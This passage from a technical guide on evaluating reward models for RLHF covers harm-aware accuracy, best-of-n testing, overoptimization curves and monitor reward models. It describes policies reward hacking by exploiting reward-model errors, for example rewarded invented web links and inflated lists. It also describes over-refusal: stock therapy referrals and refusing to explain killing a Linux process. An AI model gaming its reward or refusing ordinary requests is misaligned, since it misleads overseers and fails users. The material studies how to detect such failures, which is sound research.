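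Earlier experiments had found that more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models. In 2024, Yanjun Chen and others called this the *accuracy paradox*. Reward variance offers one explanation, since a policy can improve slowly under an accurate reward model, and training with a fixed budget may stop before it catches up. Reward variance can't explain why a more accurate reward model would do worse in best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice.

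### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some have little effect on reinforcement learning and others speed it up. In a simplified setting where learning about one response doesn't affect the others, the strength of the push towards a response is

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

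Training makes a response much more common only if it scores highly and the policy already writes it reasonably often. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards a response is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy will mostly learn to write the mediocre response, and once it writes almost nothing else, it has little variation left to learn from.

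If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98. The push towards the excellent response becomes about 0.02, and the mediocre response gets slightly less likely. The mistake helps the policy reach the excellent response sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

They divide errors into three kinds:

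- **Harmful.** The reward model gives a bad response a very high score, and the policy learns to write it. A moderately high score can also do harm if the policy often writes the response, because training can stall there.
- **Benign.** The reward model gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, so the response usually becomes less common anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.
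- **Beneficial.** The reward model gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise settle on.

The proof of the claim about rare responses covers only a limited amount of training, so it doesn't contradict the example of the one-in-1,000 flaw. As training gets longer, the probability below which a response is covered by the guarantee shrinks exponentially, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run can be dangerous in a long one.

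Shang and colleagues also saw training stall with a real language model. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompts with two instructions each. When one instruction was much easier to follow and the model got half the reward for following either, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could teach it both. Partial rewards worked better in some other cases, so the initial difficulty of the instructions doesn't fully determine the outcome.

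### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to change how accuracy counts errors. Their *harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if

score of the rejected response < max(score of the preferred response, policy's average score).

The policy's average is the mean reward of the responses it writes to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count it as an error if the policy's average is 0.8, because training would make both responses less common. If the average is 0.3, harm-aware accuracy does count it, because training would push the policy towards the rejected response.

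The measure can overstate a reward model's quality. If the preferred response is excellent, scoring it below the policy's average discourages something the policy should learn, but the comparison still counts as correct. A reward model that scored every test response below that average would get 100%, however badly it ranked them. Trainers should therefore also report ordinary accuracy, to show how many comparisons count as correct only because of the threshold.

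To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, using RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. ArmoRM again served as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the increase in gold score than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help.

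Every correlation in the main experiment was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so results from a single policy can't show that harm-aware accuracy is a better predictor. The evidence that it is better comes from similar improvements with another dataset, another gold model and a GPT model as judge. Measuring accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead of the prompts used for policy training made the predictions markedly worse.

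### Why the correlations differ so much

| Study | Reward models | How the policy was optimized | Correlation with accuracy or benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113, varied | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, public | DPO | 0.77 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10, differing in label noise | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 (ranks) |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | The same 10 | PPO | 0.61 (ranks) |
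| Shang and colleagues | 13, varied | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (ranks) |

Several differences in setup might explain the gap between 0.61 and less than 0.4 in the two reinforcement learning studies, but no experiment has isolated the reasons.

The most likely reason is that the ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* differed mainly in how many labels had been flipped. Flipping more labels makes a reward model both less accurate and a worse guide for the policy, so accuracy should correlate with policy quality. The reward models that Shang and colleagues used differed in many ways, and two with the same accuracy could have very different biases. Another experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* supports this explanation. The correlation was much lower for reward models trained on different portions of the data than for those trained on the same data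 from different base models. The researchers note, however, that the models trained on different portions were very similar in accuracy, which would also make them harder to rank.

The gold models differed too. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the gold model and the proxies all started from the same Llama model, so they probably shared many errors that the experiment couldn't count. Shang and colleagues' gold model, ArmoRM, had less in common with many of the reward models they tested. Differences in reward variance could also have weakened their correlations, because reward models from different developers may spread out their scores for a policy's responses by very different amounts. A narrow range of reward model quality is a less likely explanation, since they chose models with a wide range of benchmark scores.

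If these explanations are right, accuracy is most useful for comparing reward models from the same recipe, such as checkpoints from one run or models trained on cleaner and noisier versions of the same labels. It is much less reliable for choosing among public reward models from different developers. A low score is still a good reason to reject one of these models, but a lead of a few points says little about which to prefer. Someone choosing among several acceptable models will learn more from optimizing a small policy against each one than from comparing their accuracy.

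## Testing the reward model on a small policy before the main run

Best-of-n sampling takes the least compute to show how a reward model behaves under optimization, because it changes no parameters. A short reinforcement learning run on a small policy takes more compute and optimizes more strongly against the reward model, and some reward models that do well under best-of-n fail in this test.

### Best-of-n as a first test

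The trainer takes a few hundred prompts that were not used to train the reward model and samples, say, 64 responses to each from the starting policy. For each prompt, the trainer selects the response the reward model scores highest among the first n, with n set to 4, 16 and 64, and people or a program judge the selected responses. If quality keeps rising with n, the highest scores are going to good responses. If quality peaks at n = 16 and is lower at n = 64, some of the highest scores are going to responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

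The reward model's own scores can't show whether its best-of-n picks are good. A pick is the highest-scoring of n responses, so it loses to a fresh sample only if the fresh sample scores highest of all n + 1. The picks therefore win about n/(n + 1) of the time, however inaccurate the reward model is. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on this win rate.

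Tasks with checkable answers give the clearest curves. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, on benchmarks of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. They dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. They plotted how often the reward model picked a correct response beside the curve for a perfect chooser. If 30% of the responses to a prompt are correct, a perfect chooser with 16 samples picks a correct one 99.7% of the time, while a random chooser does so 30% of the time.

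On MBPP Plus, a set of programming tasks, many reward models' curves turned downward as n grew. In Frick and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect programs, choosing the longer one was right only 31% of the time, so a preference for length may explain part of the decline.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the starting policy is at most

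log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

| n | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Largest share of picks the reward model prefers to a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, can give a divergence that is far too high. Suppose a policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model prefers yes. Increasing n can at most make the policy answer yes every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

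The formula is nearly exact if no two responses tie in score and every response has a very low probability. If δ is the probability of the most likely response, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, a δ of 0.00001 keeps the error below 0.1 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition. For one-word answers, which don't, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the starting policy's probability for the response the reward model picked.

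### Estimating the whole curve from one batch

Using only the first 4 of 64 responses to estimate best-of-4 wastes the other 60. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a better method that averages over every possible group of n responses without listing the groups.

The trainer samples N responses to a prompt and sorts them from the lowest learned score to the highest. The response at rank i is the pick in every group that contains it and n − 1 of the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

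C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the weighted average of the responses' judged quality.

For example, suppose a judge rates four responses 2, 5, 9 and 6, listed from the lowest learned score to the highest. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The second response has the higher learned score in one pair, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (5 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 6)/6 ≈ 6.83. The full curve for n = 1 to 4 is 5.50, 6.83, 6.75 and 6.00. It falls after n = 2 because the reward model gives its highest score to the response the judge rates second best.

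The trainer then averages the curves over all prompts. The averaged curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, because at n = N only one response per prompt counts. With 500 prompts and 64 responses each, the estimate for n = 1 uses 32,000 responses and the estimate for n = 64 uses 500. If the curve matters up to n = 64, sampling more than 64 responses per prompt is worthwhile.

### How many human judgments it takes

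People can't read 32,000 responses, so a human test usually compares the reward model's picks at two or three values of n with random responses from the starting policy. Annotators should see the two responses in each pair in random order, without knowing which one the reward model picked.

The standard error formula for accuracy also applies to win rates, with p set to 0.5 for rates near 50%. If the picks win 55% of the time, it takes about 385 judgments for the 95% interval to exclude 50%.

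That number is a minimum, because if the true win rate is 55%, the observed rate will fall below 55% about half the time, and 385 judgments will then be too few to detect the difference. The last column below gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Win rate | Judgments if the observed rate is exactly this | Judgments for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,401 | 4,900 |
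| 55% | 385 | 780 |
| 60% | 97 | 190 |

These counts assume one judgment per prompt. A win rate of 55% is a realistic target, since the best policy Frick and colleagues trained reached about that rate. Disagreement between annotators also brings win rates closer to 50%. For example, if 84% of annotators agree on each pair and the majority favours the pick on 65% of prompts, the pick wins only 60% of individual judgments.

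To compare two reward models, the trainer can have both pick a response from the same batch and ask people to judge only the prompts where the picks differ. If they differ on 60% of prompts, 385 judgments require about 640 prompts.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but its reliability depends on the task and the instructions. In 2024 tests by Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 chose the correct maths answer over an incorrect one 86% of the time with one set of instructions and 63% with another. On programming tasks it scored 54% and 52%, hardly better than guessing.

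Newer judges' ratings can still differ from human preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rate responses on six qualities and combined the ratings into a score. The better response scored higher in 86.1% of RewardBench pairs, but the scores matched only 59.3% of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 66.5% for a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters. The judge rated each response separately, and might have done better if it had compared the two directly.

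More judgments can make up for a judge's random mistakes. If a judge agrees with people on 60% of pairs and errs at random on the rest, a policy that wins 55% of comparisons judged by people will win about 51% of those judged by the judge. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 9,600 judgments, each on a different prompt, which is affordable when the judge is a language model.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model don't average out. Suppose the reward model's picks are no better than the responses they compete with, but on half the prompts the pick is a list and its competitor is prose. If people don't care about the format and the judge prefers lists 80% of the time, people will prefer the picks 50% of the time and the judge will prefer them 65% of the time. Collecting more judgments would make the 65% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%. Shared mistakes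 are a serious risk if the judge and the reward model learned from similar labels, and a greater one if the judge also labelled the reward model's training data.

*WebGPT* reduced this risk by judging with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparisons. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected these scores to be too optimistic for much larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

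A trainer can check whether the judge shares the reward model's errors by collecting human judgments at both a small and a large n. Suppose the judge overstates the human win rate by 2 points at n = 4 and by 9 points at n = 64. With 1,000 human judgments at each n, chance would rarely produce such an increase, so the judge is probably rewarding some of the same flaws as the reward model.

### A short reinforcement learning run

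This test can be small. Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass over 20,000 prompts, evaluating it on 500 held-out prompts every 50 steps.

When comparing reward models, the trainer should keep everything else the same, including the starting policy, the prompts and their order, the sampling temperature, the length limit, the learning rate and the batch size. The effect of a given KL penalty strength depends on the scale of the scores, so the trainer should first rescale each reward model to the same average spread of scores on the starting policy's responses to a prompt. This removes most of the initial difference in reward variance, which is fine if the main run uses the same rescaling.

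Policies trained against the same reward model can differ because of their random seeds. With two seeds per reward model, the difference between two average results must be about 4.3 times the standard deviation between seeds before its 95% interval excludes zero. With three seeds this falls to 2.3 times, and with five to 1.5 times. Three seeds is therefore a sensible minimum. Someone comparing two training recipes should also train several reward models with each, since training five policies against one reward model doesn't measure how much reward models from the same recipe vary.

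It is better to compare the policies at equal KL divergence than after an equal number of steps. Suppose that after 300 steps policy A has gained 0.8 in judged quality at 12 nats, and policy B has gained 0.7 at 5 nats. If A had gained only 0.5 when it passed 5 nats, B's reward model produced more improvement at the same divergence, even though A is ahead at step 300. Training B to 12 nats would then show whether it keeps its lead there.

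KL divergence is less useful for comparing different optimization methods. According to OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a small amount of divergence achieves more optimization with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

The trainer should also read the outputs whose scores most exceed the starting policy's average on the same prompt, since raw scores aren't comparable across prompts. If 5% of these outputs share a flaw, reading 50 of them will turn up at least one example 92% of the time. If only 1% share it, the chance is 39%. A random sample of all outputs is also worth reading, to see how common any flaw is.

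A failure on a small policy is more informative than a pass, because a more capable policy may exploit the reward model in ways the small one missed. Pan and others found that larger policies sometimes scored higher on a badly designed reward while doing worse at the real task. Those rewards were written by hand, but the same could happen with learned ones.

### Why passing best-of-n is not enough

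Best-of-n applies only light optimization. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

Best-of-n also chooses only among responses that the starting policy writes. If one response in a million exploits the reward model, 64 samples on each of 500 prompts have only about a 3% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning can develop an exploit gradually, by rewarding responses that come a little closer to it at each step.

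Fang and colleagues' results show the difference. They had several annotators' votes on each pair and trained three standard kinds of reward model:

- a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response
- a Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority vote
- a Gaussian model, which predicts an average and a variance for each response's reward

The majority-vote, Gaussian and vote-share reward models performed similarly in best-of-n up to n = 64, according to a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters. During PPO, the policies trained against the majority-vote and Gaussian models quickly got worse. RewardBench accuracy did not predict this, since those two models scored 75.9% and 73.2%, higher than the vote-share model's 71.7%.

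The researchers' own method adds rough labels showing whether each response is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one. Reward models trained this way performed best in best-of-n sampling and stayed stable in PPO.

Fang and colleagues attribute the declines to reward hacking, but the scale of the scores may also have contributed. Training on majority votes produced larger margins than training on vote shares, and larger margins weaken the effect of a given KL penalty. The paper's list of PPO settings includes a single penalty, 0.02, and doesn't mention rescaling the scores or the number of seeds. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would show whether the majority-vote model is a worse training signal or just moved the policy further from its starting point. Best-of-n could not have detected a problem with the scale, because rescaling the scores doesn't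 change which response ranks highest.

### Training a fresh policy

A reward model may work for the policy that trained alongside it and fail for a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this in simulated environments with a known true reward. In each round of training, a simulated annotator compared pieces of the policy's behaviour, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained on the updated reward. The researchers then froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from random starting weights, and measured the new policy's true reward.

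One environment was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. The researchers always used 2,000 comparisons but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward model. Longer training between rounds improved the original policies but made the new ones worse.

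McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because the better policies rarely behaved badly. With the longest training, nearly all the labelled behaviour already earned a high true reward, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts out behaving badly, so it needs that guidance.

The second environment was a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave it high scores by mistake. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost no reward. With an ensemble of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

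Longer training didn't harm new policies in a simpler grid, so the HalfCheetah result isn't universal. The tasks were also much simpler than writing text. If a developer only needs the original policy, the reward model's failure on new ones doesn't matter. McKinney and colleagues reply that a method whose reward model works only for the original policy has learned a policy, not a reward function. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) had found that a learned reward could differ greatly from the true one and still produce almost equally good policies in the test environments.

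Later results were more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But on the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than it had during reward correction. A successful test is therefore evidence only for about as much training as the test included.

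Language-model policies don't start from random weights, but a similar problem can arise when developers collect comparisons over several rounds. By the last round, most comparisons may be between good responses. If they then use the final reward model to train a new policy from an earlier checkpoint, the reward model has to score much weaker responses.

*RewardBench 2* reports the closest published counterpart, a drop in policy quality when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages. That experiment changed the reward model's origin but not the policy's, so it doesn't isolate the failure McKinney and colleagues studied. To test for that failure directly, the trainer would freeze the final reward model, train new policies from the original supervised model and from another base model, and compare them with the existing policy at equal KL divergence.

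### Telling a bad reward from a failed optimization

A poor policy doesn't prove that the reward model is bad because, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* points out, the fault could also lie in the optimization. For instance, the learning rate may be too low, or the code may assign rewards to the wrong responses.

A control run can separate the two. The trainer uses the same policy, code and settings on maths or other problems with known answers, and replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answers. The checker's rewards need the same spread as the reward model's scores. The policy should already solve each problem some of the time, because it gets no useful signal from problems it always or never solves.

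| Learned reward | Judged quality | Control run | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Improves | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | Improves | The scores are too close together, or the KL penalty is too strong for them |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | Barely changes | The training setup is faulty |

Training one policy with the checker and another with the reward model, on the same problems, shows how much improvement is lost to the reward model's errors. Suppose the starting policy solves 40% of the problems, and training raises this to 62% with the checker and 51% with the reward model. The reward model then produced half the gain that the checker did. If both policies had stayed at 40%, the comparison would not help evaluate the reward model.

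Settings that pass a control on maths may still fail on open-ended writing, where responses are longer and scores vary differently. A second control can use the writing prompts with a simple rule, such as rewarding answers under 100 words. If the policy can't learn that rule, the trainer should fix the setup before judging the reward model.

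## Watching for overoptimization during the full training run

A reward model's held-out accuracy can't change while a policy trains against it, because the reward model is frozen and the test comparisons are fixed. But the policy's responses do change. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 22,000 times (e^10) more likely under that policy than under the starting one, so a test set of a few thousand responses from the starting policy may contain nothing similar. The reliability diagram goes out of date for the same reason. A short run on a small policy is evidence only about the amount of optimization it applied.

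### How true quality rises and then falls

Before 2022, researchers had often seen policies get worse under too much optimization, but human labels were too expensive for careful measurements. Gao and colleagues made these measurements with their gold reward model. They took a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and optimized it against each proxy with either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They then plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

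best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α controls the early gain and β controls how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

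The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is only weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

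Responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show what such a decline can look like. Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The learned score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response was a sentence about potholes. Its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes errors on riddles too.

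Larger reward models delayed the decline. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the data worked less well than adding new comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000.

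Gao and colleagues also expected two reward models with the same validation loss to withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues later saw differences among reward models of the same size, which is a reason to doubt it.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its learned and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about the behavior of much larger policies.

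Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't help the policy reach a higher gold score at a given divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, but Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. A trainer should therefore test the penalty before relying on it for more than slowing the policy down.

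### What later experiments changed

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings, including with methods such as DPO that train a policy without a separate reward model. But scores don't always fall at the divergences researchers have tested. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the scores from one gold model stayed nearly flat.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one for the best gold score a policy can reach. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K trained on M comparisons can gain at most

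σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further can't raise this limit.

The rule implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. It doesn't give the total divergence allowed, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The derivation also assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, whereas a reward model learns from some responses how to score others.

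The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They leave little doubt that returns diminish steeply, but they don't settle the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. With noiseless labels, the square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. These results all come from best-of-n or from reweighting a fixed set of responses, so they don't show how much divergence is safe in a reinforcement learning run.

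### Two runs with the same log

The table shows two invented runs. Their true quality follows the reinforcement learning formula with α = 0.5, and β is 0.1 for run A and 0.3 for run B.

| KL divergence, both runs | Learned reward, both runs | True quality, run A | True quality, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
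| 16 | 2.4 | 1.45 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 1.70 | 0.09 |

A trainer sees only the first two columns. Run B's true reward peaks at a divergence of about 4 and then loses nearly all of its gain, while its learned reward keeps rising exactly as fast as run A's. A divergence limit of 30 nats would not stop either run.

The shape of the learned reward curve doesn't help detect overoptimization either. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that learned reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They hoped such regularities would make unexpected behaviour easier to detect, but Gao and colleagues saw roughly the same relationship at high divergences, where the gold score was falling.

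The formula can't predict the peak unless the trainer already has true scores to fit it to. Even then, small errors in the fit can change the prediction a lot for reinforcement learning, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If β for run A were 0.11 instead of 0.10, the predicted peak would fall from about 3,000 nats to 1,200.

### A second reward model as a monitor

A second reward model, like the one that scored best-of-n picks in *WebGPT*, can also monitor reinforcement learning. The trainer splits the comparisons in half by prompt, trains a reward model on each half, and optimizes the policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores need a common scale, with the starting policy's average score set to 0 on each.

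Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes against reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, and also scored the policies with a separate monitor reward model. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the monitor's score was lower. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit, and policies trained against them eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter monitor.

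Like ensemble disagreement, the split can miss any error that both halves of the data contain. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with the same spread: true quality, an error both models learned from the annotators, and an error specific to one half. If optimization raises the learned reward by 3 points, each part contributes 1 point on average. The monitor's score rises by 2 points because it includes the shared error, but true quality rises by only 1.

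Bai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their data contain a likely example. They didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The reward models trained on the two halves of the data could both learn to reward invented links, and the monitor's score would then rise along with the policy's reward.

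A widening gap alone is also a poor warning sign. In the three-part example, the gap grows steadily even though quality is improving, because optimization always favours errors specific to the training reward model. A monitor score that levels off or falls is a stronger warning. The researchers treat the split as a cheaper substitute for having people compare checkpoints, and a trainer should use it to decide when to pay for that comparison.

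The main drawback is that each reward model learns from half the data. For a large dataset, the loss is modest. By the formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 would lose about a tenth of the improvement in peak gold score that comes from increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000. Splitting 4,000 comparisons, however, would leave each model with 2,000, about the size below which Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning.

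### New labels on the policy's own responses

Only new human labels can reveal errors that both reward models share, and only if those labels don't contain the same errors. The trainer can have annotators compare responses from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint on held-out prompts, both at a few planned points in the run and whenever the monitor's score stops rising. The trainer can then use these labels to calculate the current policy's win rate and to measure the reward model's accuracy and calibration on the responses it is now scoring.

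Suppose the reward model predicts, on average, an 80% chance that annotators will prefer the current policy's response to the starting policy's, but they prefer it on only 62% of 300 prompts. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the reward model is clearly overrating the new responses. The policy is still better than it was at the start, but it may be worse than it was halfway through, which only a comparison with an intermediate checkpoint can show.

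A drop in accuracy on new responses may just mean that they are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues measured one reward model's accuracy on three test sets, each with better responses than the last. It was 74% on responses from the initial models, 70% on responses selected with a reward model, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They had trained the reward model on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the decline.

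They also compared the improvement their reward model predicted during training with the improvement crowdworkers reported. The predicted improvement was much larger, as it would be if the policy were exploiting the reward model. But much of the gap disappeared when they scored the conversations the crowdworkers had seen. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the human test the models being compared had also written the earlier replies. It therefore makes sense to score the exact responses annotators judged before attributing such a gap to the reward model.

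Adding up margins can also exaggerate the discrepancy. If checkpoint C beats B by a margin of 2 and B beats A by 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat A 98% of the time. The real rate may be lower, even if the 88% predicted for each step is right, because people's preferences don't have to add up along a single scale. Comparing C with A directly avoids the problem.

### Length, stock phrases and range of scores

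A trainer can compute some warning signs at every evaluation without labels. The most useful are average response length, the share of responses with lists or headings, the share of refusals, and the phrases whose frequency has risen most since the start of the run. Tracking these would have revealed the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in about half of their policy's responses.

Bai and colleagues describe a failure of this kind from an earlier stage of their project. Many of their policies gave nearly the same exaggerated reply to every slightly sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The reward model had learned that declining to engage was the least harmful response. It had few examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests because crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful response at each turn of the harmlessness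 conversations.

One clue was that the policy's scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers lay in the upper tail of the scores in the training data, where the reward model had seen few examples. Its scores on ordinary requests for help were still within the usual range, so a single average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden the difference. Because raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, it is safer to compare the policy's scores with those of ordinary responses to the same prompts.

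The evaluation prompts should include some for which the stock reply would be plainly wrong. In Lambert's example, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". He cautions against blaming such refusals on RLHF alone, since developers' data guidelines and system prompts also contributed.

Falling variety in the responses is another sign of overoptimization. A trainer can measure it by sampling several responses to each prompt and counting the phrases they share. Variety can also fall for harmless reasons, since reinforcement learning normally narrows a policy's output and many questions have one best answer. None of these surface measures can distinguish a useful change from a harmful one, but a false alarm takes little time to check because a person can read 50 responses in an hour or two.

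### Outliers in a reward model's internal representations

Some detectors look for unusual responses in the reward model's internal representations. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each response into a vector before scoring it. The training loss includes a penalty on how much information the vector carries, which encourages the model to keep only what helps to predict preferences. The detector then works in four steps:

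1. Compute the vectors for many responses from the starting policy, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For a new response with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). This gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting responses vary little.
3. Flag the response if a D² this large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. If the starting vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution (chi-squared), which gives this probability.
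4. Report the share of responses flagged, which the researchers call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

For example, vectors might have two independent entries with variances 4 and 0.25. A response that deviates by 3 in the first entry has D² = 9/4 = 2.25, and a value at least that large occurs by chance 32% of the time. A response that deviates by only 2 in the second entry has D² = 4/0.25 = 16, which is reached by chance 0.03% of the time, so the detector flags it.

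*InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, measured deviations in the compressed representation with a different statistic, the Cluster Separation Index. It also found that overoptimized responses appear as outliers.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they were too cautious, missed the point, or were verbose or repetitive. The reward-hacking responses were much further from the starting distribution than normal ones. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In the later stages, the policy also began to lose more of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged.

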